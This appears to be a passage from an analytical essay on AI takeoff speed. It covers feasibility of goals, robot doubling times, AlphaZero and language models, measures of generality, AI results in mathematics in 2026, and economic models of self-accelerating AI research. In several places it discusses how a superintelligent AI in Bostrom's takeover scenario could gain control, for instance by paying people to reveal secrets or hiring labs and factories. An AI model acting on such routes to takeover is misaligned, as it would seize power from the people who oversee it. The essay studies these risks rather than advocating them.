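| What the goal needs | Example | How far "almost any goal" holds |
|---|---|---|
| Computation alone | Proving a theorem | Very far, up to the limits of computing power |
| Other people's consent | Getting a treaty ratified | Far if many different people could help, much less if one particular person must agree |
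| Physical construction | Building a chip factory | Probably far in the end, but only as fast as the slowest physical step |
| Prediction of a chaotic system | Naming the rainy days of next summer | Hardly at all beyond a short horizon |
| Something that physics or mathematics rules out | Sending a signal faster than light | Not at all |

Progress can be fast on goals that need only computation, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. DeBardeleben describes a public table of records for a graph theory problem: finding the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. By October 7, 2026, people had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. He cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the table does not establish that AI caused the burst. That same month, OpenAI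 released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that it had given about 4,000 open problems.

Even computation has limits. Trying every key of a modern cipher with 256-bit keys takes about 10^77 attempts. Bostrom estimated that a civilization could perform at least 10^85 operations using the accessible universe, so the search is possible in principle, but only for an agent that already controlled many galaxies. A faster attack may exist, since nobody has proved that there isn't one. Other goals are mathematically impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

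If a goal needs people's consent, the experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI would do well when any of several thousand people could help, but might fail when it needed one particular senator to vote for a treaty. Some goals also need an institution to take responsibility. DeBardeleben argues that authority and public legitimacy must come from institutions, and that agents can improve the analysis behind a decision but cannot supply either. A superintelligence could still get a lot done through officials who welcomed its advice.

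The table sorts ways of reaching a goal as much as it sorts goals. A goal is only as hard as the easiest way to reach it, so it may be achievable even if one method is impossible. For example, it is mathematically impossible, even for a superintelligent AI, to work out a message from its encrypted version if it was encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. But an AI that wanted to know what the message said could pay the recipient to reveal it.

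This is why the absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the unpredictability of next summer's weather, offer little protection against the kind of takeover that Bostrom describes. To take control of a country, an AI needs people to cooperate and things to be built, and the obstacles to those are mostly time, money and opposition.

### Robots, factories and hired people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect the physical world to hold AI back for long. They think AI that can accelerate research could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. They also think AI could soon direct human workers, robots and whole factories, and that the factories could produce more robots, which would build more factories.

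The protein experiment gives their view some support. An ordinary partnership between two companies was enough to get the designs made, and no one at Onava had to be tricked. An AI with a bank account could place similar orders with many laboratories, machine shops and delivery firms, most of which would have no reason to ask who the customer was. It might not need to build much itself, since it could buy products from existing factories. If it wanted more than it could pay for, it would again depend on the consent of the people who run those factories.

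But hiring more people speeds up only the work that they can do side by side. Suppose a new material takes ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes three weeks and depends on the results of the last. The series takes 30 weeks. With a hundred laboratories, the AI could try a hundred times as many variants in each round and might learn enough to finish in four rounds, which would still take 12 weeks. Cells grow at their own rate, concrete needs time to harden, and a ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign they can trust.

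How fast robots could build more robots depends on the doubling time, which is how long the robots and their factories take to produce as many again. The world has roughly five million industrial robots. Reaching five billion would take about ten doublings, or ten years if each doubling takes a year and ten months if each takes a month. The doubling time has to include building everything that goes into making a robot, including mines, power stations and chip factories, and a new chip factory alone usually takes years to build today. AI could redesign all of this, and a society in a hurry could drop a lot of regulation. Still, ten years would give people and governments plenty of time to notice the robots multiplying, and even ten months is far from overnight.

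Living things are the best reason to think construction could go much faster. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes using sugar and a few minerals, so physics allows a machine to copy itself in far less than a year. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on this. An AI that could design something as capable as a bacterium, and make it build whatever the AI specified, would not have to wait for factories.

However, even the stripped-down bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute created in 2016 needs 473 genes, and the researchers did not know the function of about a third of them. It would take many rounds of testing to go from making proteins that bind to one target 11% of the time to making hundreds of new ones that work together, even if a superintelligence needed far fewer rounds than we would. At three weeks a round, 50 rounds would take nearly three years.

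## AlphaZero, language models and whether narrow AI becomes general

An AI that could persuade an engineer, break into a network and design a protein would have to be good at very different kinds of work. Most AI programs so far have been good at only one kind. AlphaZero, which the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and within hours or days it played each better than any human. It did not become more general as it improved, though people often cite it as proof that a machine can improve overnight.

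### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search that uses the network to look ahead. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. Before each move of a practice game, the search ran 800 simulations, which took 40 milliseconds in chess. Each simulation followed promising moves to a position the search had not yet examined, then used the network to score that position. Moves with good average scores got more of the remaining simulations.

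The search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from it. After the games, the program adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

*(z − v)² − Σ π log p*

Here *v* is the result the network predicted and *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). For each move, *p* is the network's probability and *π* is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The full formula has another term, which keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first term shown here improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second makes it imitate the search. A better network improves the search, which gives the network something better to imitate. This cycle began with random games.

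Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, give the times for the final version:

| Game | Program it had to beat | Time to overtake it | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 30 hours | 13 days |

The 2017 version had a shorter run for Go, which took 34 hours and overtook the same AlphaGo after eight.

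AlphaZero's training took only hours, but it used a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network, or 16 in the final version, according to VentureBeat. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. The chess run included 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour, day and night.

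After training, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so its better judgement of positions made up for searching far fewer of them.

### One algorithm, three narrow players

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. This is true of the learning algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not have made a legal move in Go. Its output covered 4,672 ways of moving a chess piece, while the shogi network's covered 11,259 ways of moving or dropping a shogi piece. Nothing one network learned helped the others, whereas a person who knows chess has a head start in shogi.

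The algorithm also depended on features of board games that are missing from most human work, such as negotiating treaties. The programmers supplied the exact rules, so the search could calculate exactly what position each move would lead to. Each game ended with an indisputable score. Practice required only computing time, and bad moves harmed no one. The program had an opponent of exactly its own strength from the start, so even random play produced wins and losses to learn from.

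DeepMind later removed one of these requirements. Its program MuZero (2019) planned ahead without a copy of the rules, because it learned to predict what its moves would lead to. It also mastered Atari video games. But it still needed a score and nearly free practice, and its developers trained it separately for each game.

### What an overnight rise in one game shows

By Grace's figures, computer chess took about four decades to get from amateur level to the world championship. AlphaZero covered the same range and more in an afternoon. Reaching human level therefore doesn't have to slow a learning system down, and anyone who expects AI to pause there needs a separate reason.

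However, AlphaZero learned quickly because each round of practice was fast. Its training consisted of 700,000 rounds of adjustments. If each round had required an hour of laboratory work, training would have taken 80 years.

AlphaZero also improved only at the game. Its learning algorithm, which people had designed after years of work on its predecessors, stayed the same throughout training. Good's argument requires a system that gets better at designing AI systems, and no amount of chess practice produces that ability. AlphaZero's progress slowed too, since it overtook Stockfish less than halfway through training and improved much less after that.

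AlphaZero also added little to the abilities the world already had. Computers had played chess better than any human for twenty years, and AlphaZero was somewhat better than the best of them. A training run can start with no skill and surpass every human within hours, even when the result is only a little better than the best existing system. The gap that matters for takeoff is the one between a new system and the best existing one.

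### How language models gained breadth

Language models became broad by a different route. Developers call the first step of their training, the prediction of text, pretraining. It reduces

*−log p(the word that actually came next)*

averaged over all the text. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 for that word, and one that gave it a hundredth has a loss of 4.6.

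Predicting text is a single narrow task, but doing it well takes many skills, because people write about almost everything. To predict the next line of a computer program, it helps to know what the program is for. Predicting the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" takes geography, and predicting the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic. Chess games are also recorded as text, and in 2023 one of OpenAI's language models could play at about the level of a good club player. AlphaZero would have beaten it easily, but could not have explained the rules to a child or translated them into French.

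Pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue text the way people would have. Developers then train it on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the words of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely.

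This is much closer to AlphaZero, but it would not work from a random start. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the chance of producing one particular 50-word answer at random is about 1 in 10^235, so there would be no successes to learn from. Pretraining improves the model until it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including a right answer. If its success rate is 0.01%, that chance is 0.16%. Practice therefore works best on problems the model can only sometimes solve, and as the model improves, harder problems come within its reach.

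By July 2025, this kind of training had enabled a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI to score 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

The two steps help explain why current systems are so uneven. Pretraining gives them some knowledge of nearly everything, and the second step makes them extremely good at some tasks that a computer can mark. It is much less clear how far those later gains spread to work that can't be marked automatically.

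### Two mathematical results from 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. By scaling the grid more cleverly, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for a fixed *δ* above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

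That is a tiny improvement for any number of points a person could draw, since a trillion raised to the power 0.014 is about 1.5. But it settled a question that had been open for nearly 80 years. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems that contain many more numbers of length one. It used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof written in Lean, a program that checks every step. That version takes only two earlier published results as given.

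OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise calls the system a large language model trained for general reasoning. This is a big change from AlphaZero, which was designed for one class of games.

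*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives nine mathematicians' views on what the disproof shows about AI. Thomas Bloom explains that people had missed the disproof because finding it would have required someone to spend serious time trying to refute a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalize his old construction, and know the right part of number theory. He credits the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Breadth was an advantage because few people who work on arrangements of points also know class field theory.

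Timothy Gowers at first misunderstood the news and spent an evening thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine getting there by trying many things, without a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by roughly

*2^k + t*

where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find the proof, and *t* is the time the expert would then need. Each extra bit of hint doubles the number of possibilities that someone without hints has to try. The hints for the disproof would start with "look for a counterexample", which is a single bit, although a surprising one. Gowers guessed that the whole set was fairly short, so AI might be better than people at problems of this style without being better at mathematics in general. He also bet that this explanation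 would not last and that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away so easily.

He seems to have been right within six months. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For both, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. The only difference is that some products in the determinant have a minus sign (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*, 2026). A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the best known method for the permanent needs about 20 million, and this roughly doubles with each added row.

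Valiant conjectured that no shortcut made of additions and multiplications can keep the permanent's cost below a fixed power of the table's size. The AI proofs confirm this. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), OpenAI's proof shows that for *m* rows the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

*exp(c × (log m ÷ log log m)²)*

for some constant *c* above zero. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*, though it is far below the doubling of the best known method.

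A proof that VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible shortcut at once, so no lucky find could have settled the conjecture. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the work went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford says that the more famous question of whether P equals NP will still need new methods.

Less is known about how general these systems were. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with the claimed proof, but it is unclear from the description how much extra training in mathematics the model had. The same model also wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, so it did three rather different kinds of work.

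The range of things that closely related models did in 2026 is better evidence of breadth. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Released GPT-6 models broke into the Zero Energy network and designed proteins. DeepMind would have needed a new program for each of these tasks.

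The successes still came with many failures. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result. In June, a few weeks after the Erdős result, mathematicians set ten research-level problems, and the best model got six or seven basically right, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

### Can generality be scored?

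*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists use. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and an AI with 100 points would count as generally intelligent.

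| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The largest gain was in reasoning, which fits the shift towards training on problems with checkable answers. The zero for long-term memory means that neither model could retain new information for days unless someone stored a note and gave it back to the model. A person who couldn't form lasting memories could be a brilliant mathematician but would struggle to run a company or carry out a takeover.

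A total of 57 may therefore be too generous. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that under equal weights a system could score nine points for speed and nothing for memory, as if one could make up for the other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with a measure that rewards balance. One such measure is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. If it earned a single point for memory, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while its simple average would rise only from 57% to 58%. A sudden jump in measured generality can therefore result from the formula, so it helps to check which formula was used before concluding that a system has become general overnight.

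François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, criticized this way of testing before it existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. AlphaZero does poorly on this measure because it needed 44 million games of practice, far more than any human champion.

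To test the idea, Chollet made a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a new rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples. Language models did badly on them for years. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 87.5% in December 2024, though it used an enormous amount of computation.

Language models are hard to place on his scale. They are very inefficient learners, because they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet a trained model can often learn a new task from two or three examples in its instructions, although it doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

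### A compact core or many parts

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what general intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it had a compact core. If a few deep insights separate a general mind from a narrow program, one project, perhaps a small one, could find the last of them and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought intelligence, like economic growth, comes from accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. No single project could make most of them, so he expected AI to improve gradually across an industry whose members borrowed from one another.

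AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, revived the argument in 2017. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple program had taken only days to surpass centuries of accumulated knowledge of Go. Hanson replied that a simple method can do very well on one narrow class of problems, and that such success is weak evidence of how well simple methods handle varied problems.

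Language models have since made great progress on many kinds of problems, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson had defended Cyc, a decades-long effort to write common sense into a computer by hand, and dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Nearly the opposite happened. Hand-written knowledge contributed little, and models trained on raw text with one general method learned languages, law and programming together.

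But Hanson was right about much of the rest. The models needed a large part of what humanity had written down, so the accumulated content mattered as much as the algorithm. Progress came from many improvements, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. OpenAI released a proof of VP ≠ VNP about four hours after Anthropic released its own, and the two proofs differed in some key steps. No small group has found a secret that put it far ahead, and the models became broader gradually, from one version to the next.

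Yudkowsky's side can answer that the decisive insight is still to come. Astral Codex Ten's account of the dispute describes the possibility that someone develops a new kind of AI that works far better than today's, making forecasts based on the growth of computing power irrelevant. The missing piece could plausibly be durable memory or more efficient learning. If one idea supplied either of them, a system that already had the other abilities could improve a great deal at once. But the system would already have been very capable, and rivals with similar models could copy the idea once they knew of it.

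Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of specialized services, including some that develop new services, without needing a single agent that does everything. Companies do sell AI services for particular tasks, and the protein experiment relied on specialized biology models for part of the work. But Drexler expected more specialization than there has been. One underlying model now does much of the work he expected to be divided among many models, and companies run it as an agent.

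On present evidence, a simple and general learning method can produce wide abilities, as Yudkowsky expected, but those abilities required a vast amount of content and arrived gradually through a competitive industry, as Hanson expected. Neither of them foresaw this combination. It makes the claim about generality more believable than it was in 2008, but offers little support for the idea that generality would arrive suddenly.

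### An AI that is good only at AI research

A narrow system might also lead to a general one indirectly. If it excelled only at AI research, it could design a general AI without being one itself. This could happen even if skill at one task does not spread to others.

AI research has some of the features that made AlphaZero possible. Much of it is writing code, running it and comparing scores, and a system could practise on small models before trying anything on a large one. But practice can take a lot of computing, since an experiment may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

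The researcher's job may also be less narrow than it sounds. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a good score comes from a mistake, and explain to others why a project deserves more computing power. A system that could do all of this would already be fairly general, so this route to general AI might begin only after most of the problem of building it had been solved. OpenAI's agents now do some research tasks well and others badly, and cannot yet do all of this.

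Partial skill has a limited effect. In a model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI can perform a share *α* of research tasks and people have to do the others. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then run at most

*(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

times as fast as people could manage alone. Here *σ* measures how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less work on others, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about six. At 90% it is about 370. A system could thus be superhuman at most research tasks and speed up research only modestly, as long as enough of the work was left to people. The limit rises steeply as the last tasks fall, so the last few abilities to arrive matter more than their number suggests.

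Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, list further reasons why an acceleration might not last. Data, computing power or experiments could run short, and the gains could be limited to skills specific to research and development. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The risk most relevant to generality is that gains stay confined to research. An automated researcher needs a way to tell whether its new model is better. If it relies on tests that a computer can mark, it may produce models that keep improving at mathematics and programming but hardly improve at dealing with people. Whether it could avoid this depends on what current systems lack. If they lack a method, such as a way to store new memories, a good researcher could find it, try it on small models, and improve every ability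 that depends on memory. If they lack practice at dealing with real governments and armies, no better algorithm can supply it, and the AI in Bostrom's scenario would also be slow to get it.

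## A model of AI research that speeds itself up

Even an AI that was skilled only at AI research could help build a better AI researcher, which could help build a better one still. I. J. Good inferred an intelligence explosion from little more than this, but Chalmers gave an example showing that the inference can fail if each gain is smaller than the last. Economists have modeled the process with an equation, and whether it predicts an explosion depends on a few numbers that they have tried to measure.

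Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research and do it faster, which amounts to a larger research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues focus on gains from software, meaning algorithms, training data and code, and hold the stock of chips roughly constant. A company can use better software almost at once, whereas more or better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

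### A workforce of millions

By their estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks, which gives a rough equivalent of a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the workforce:

*10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers*

Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

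The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, and the loop would start with a workforce about the size of the present one. OpenAI would also have to take all of this computing power away from its customers.

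### The condition for acceleration

Bostrom had a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff was that optimization power would rise sharply near human level while recalcitrance need not rise, but he had no measurements of either.

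Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation, which researchers can fit to data:

*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software. It triples when the software needs only a third of the computing power to get the same result. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises, and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. When *λ* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. When it is below 1, progress less than doubles, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent *β* (beta) sets how quickly the work gets harder as the software improves.

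Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, or progress as a proportion of what already exists:

*growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β*

This looks much like Bostrom's formula, with effort on top and difficulty underneath. While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows with *A*, because software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant, and

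*growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)*

If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if *λ* is smaller, progress slows down. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ* ÷ *β*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Forethought gives a version of this model without exponents. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Each doubling in efficiency doubles the number of AIs, so progress speeds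 up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time.

It is less clear that *E* grows in step with *A* when better software makes the AI researchers more capable and not just cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that it does by treating an improvement in ability as an increase in the number of researchers, which they acknowledge is questionable.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

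Chan and colleagues base their main example on average estimates for three fields of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The averages are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Since *λ* − *β* is 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

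It takes about 8.5 doublings for the growth rate to rise tenfold, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then take

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

By then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

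Adding more doublings to the series hardly makes it longer. Even an infinite number of them takes only

*4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months*

So according to the equation, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Because that is impossible, the equation must stop being accurate before then. The twentieth doubling, for example, would take about 18 hours, but a single training run can now last three months. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

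Even if the equation held until the last day, an AI would have surpassed human researchers many months earlier. With one day left, the software would already be about ten million times as good as at the start. The AI might still improve enormously that night, but it would not be jumping from human level.

Physical limits would probably not stop the process after only nine doublings. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, with great uncertainty, that training efficiency could improve by a factor of about 10^12, or 40 doublings, after AI reaches the level of top human experts. The estimate assumes that the first such AI will need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and that software could then become about ten million times more efficient than the brain. The paper puts the theoretical maximum speed at about one doubling a day.

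The 17 months also depend on two choices that have little to do with *r*. One is the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but millions of new researchers should make the first doubling shorter. Forethought's rough guess is a month or two. If it took one month, progress would speed up tenfold in less than four months, and the series would end soon after.

The other choice, a *λ* of 1.40, probably makes the speed-up too fast. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic, and think the data allow a better estimate of the ratio *r* than of *λ* or *β* separately. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, and with a *λ* of 0.5, nearly four years. So an *r* above 1 shows that progress will accelerate, but not how soon the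 acceleration will matter.

### A loop that fizzles out

With *r* below 1, progress can still be fast for a while. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7, *λ* is in effect 1 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes

*2^(1/0.7 − 1) ≈ 1.35*

times as long as the last. The first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought thinks this may be similar to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems today, which also comes from better chips and higher spending. The tenth doubling would take more than a year.

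A fizzle of this kind would begin with AI that could already do all the work of AI researchers, so even a year of progress might produce a system far more capable than they are. After that, people would have more time to react, because each step would take longer than the one before.

### How well anyone knows *r*

Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort. They measured quality using published estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to train an AI to a given standard had fallen, and effort by counting papers in each field. If quality doubles more often than cumulative research does, *r* is above 1.

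The central estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward as AlphaZero did, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The evidence generally favours acceleration, but only the interval for language models excludes a fizzle.

Even that result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, during which its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on computing by about 3.7. Software quality for language models roughly tripled each year. If computing contributes two thirds of research effort and staff the rest, the growth rates (in logarithms) give

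*r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96*

Counting papers thus puts *r* for language models well above 1, while counting OpenAI's staff and computing puts it slightly below.

Each method has errors that could push the estimate up or down. OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere, and researchers and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. Including universities would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise *r*. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and including these would raise *r* too. One excellent researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case more capable AI would add more research labour than Chan and colleagues assume.

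But all the estimates come from a period when computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements work well only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained past model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. If computing power stopped growing, gains that depended on scale might largely stop too, and *r* would be lower than the historical record suggests.

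Nobody has tested the equation at anywhere near these speeds. Economists designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. The equation is therefore more useful for judging whether progress will accelerate at first than for predicting how far it will have gone a year later.

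### Computing power for experiments

AI research requires chips as well as labour. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can train only so many. If a million automated researchers had to share the same chips as a thousand, most might contribute very little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their use of computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, more careful thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the supply of experiments caps progress.

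Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per researcher. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that chips would not be a serious bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models of the day. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing got cheaper. The elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

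The table below combines Whitfill and Wu's conditions with Ho and Whitfill's estimate that computing contributes about two thirds of research effort. It assumes a fixed stock of chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | What extra labour can do | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Replace experiments | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Help, with a penalty | *r* above about 3 |
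| Below 1 | Help only up to a ceiling | Research must get easier as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. The condition in the middle row is also demanding, since none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* comes near 3.

The data behind these estimates are poor, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much computing power the companies had used for research, so they assumed it was a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant from year to year, although the second model depends on measuring that number. They say this could make the second model's estimate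 badly wrong. The first model's more hopeful result is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of computing in another way, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though not clearly different from it.

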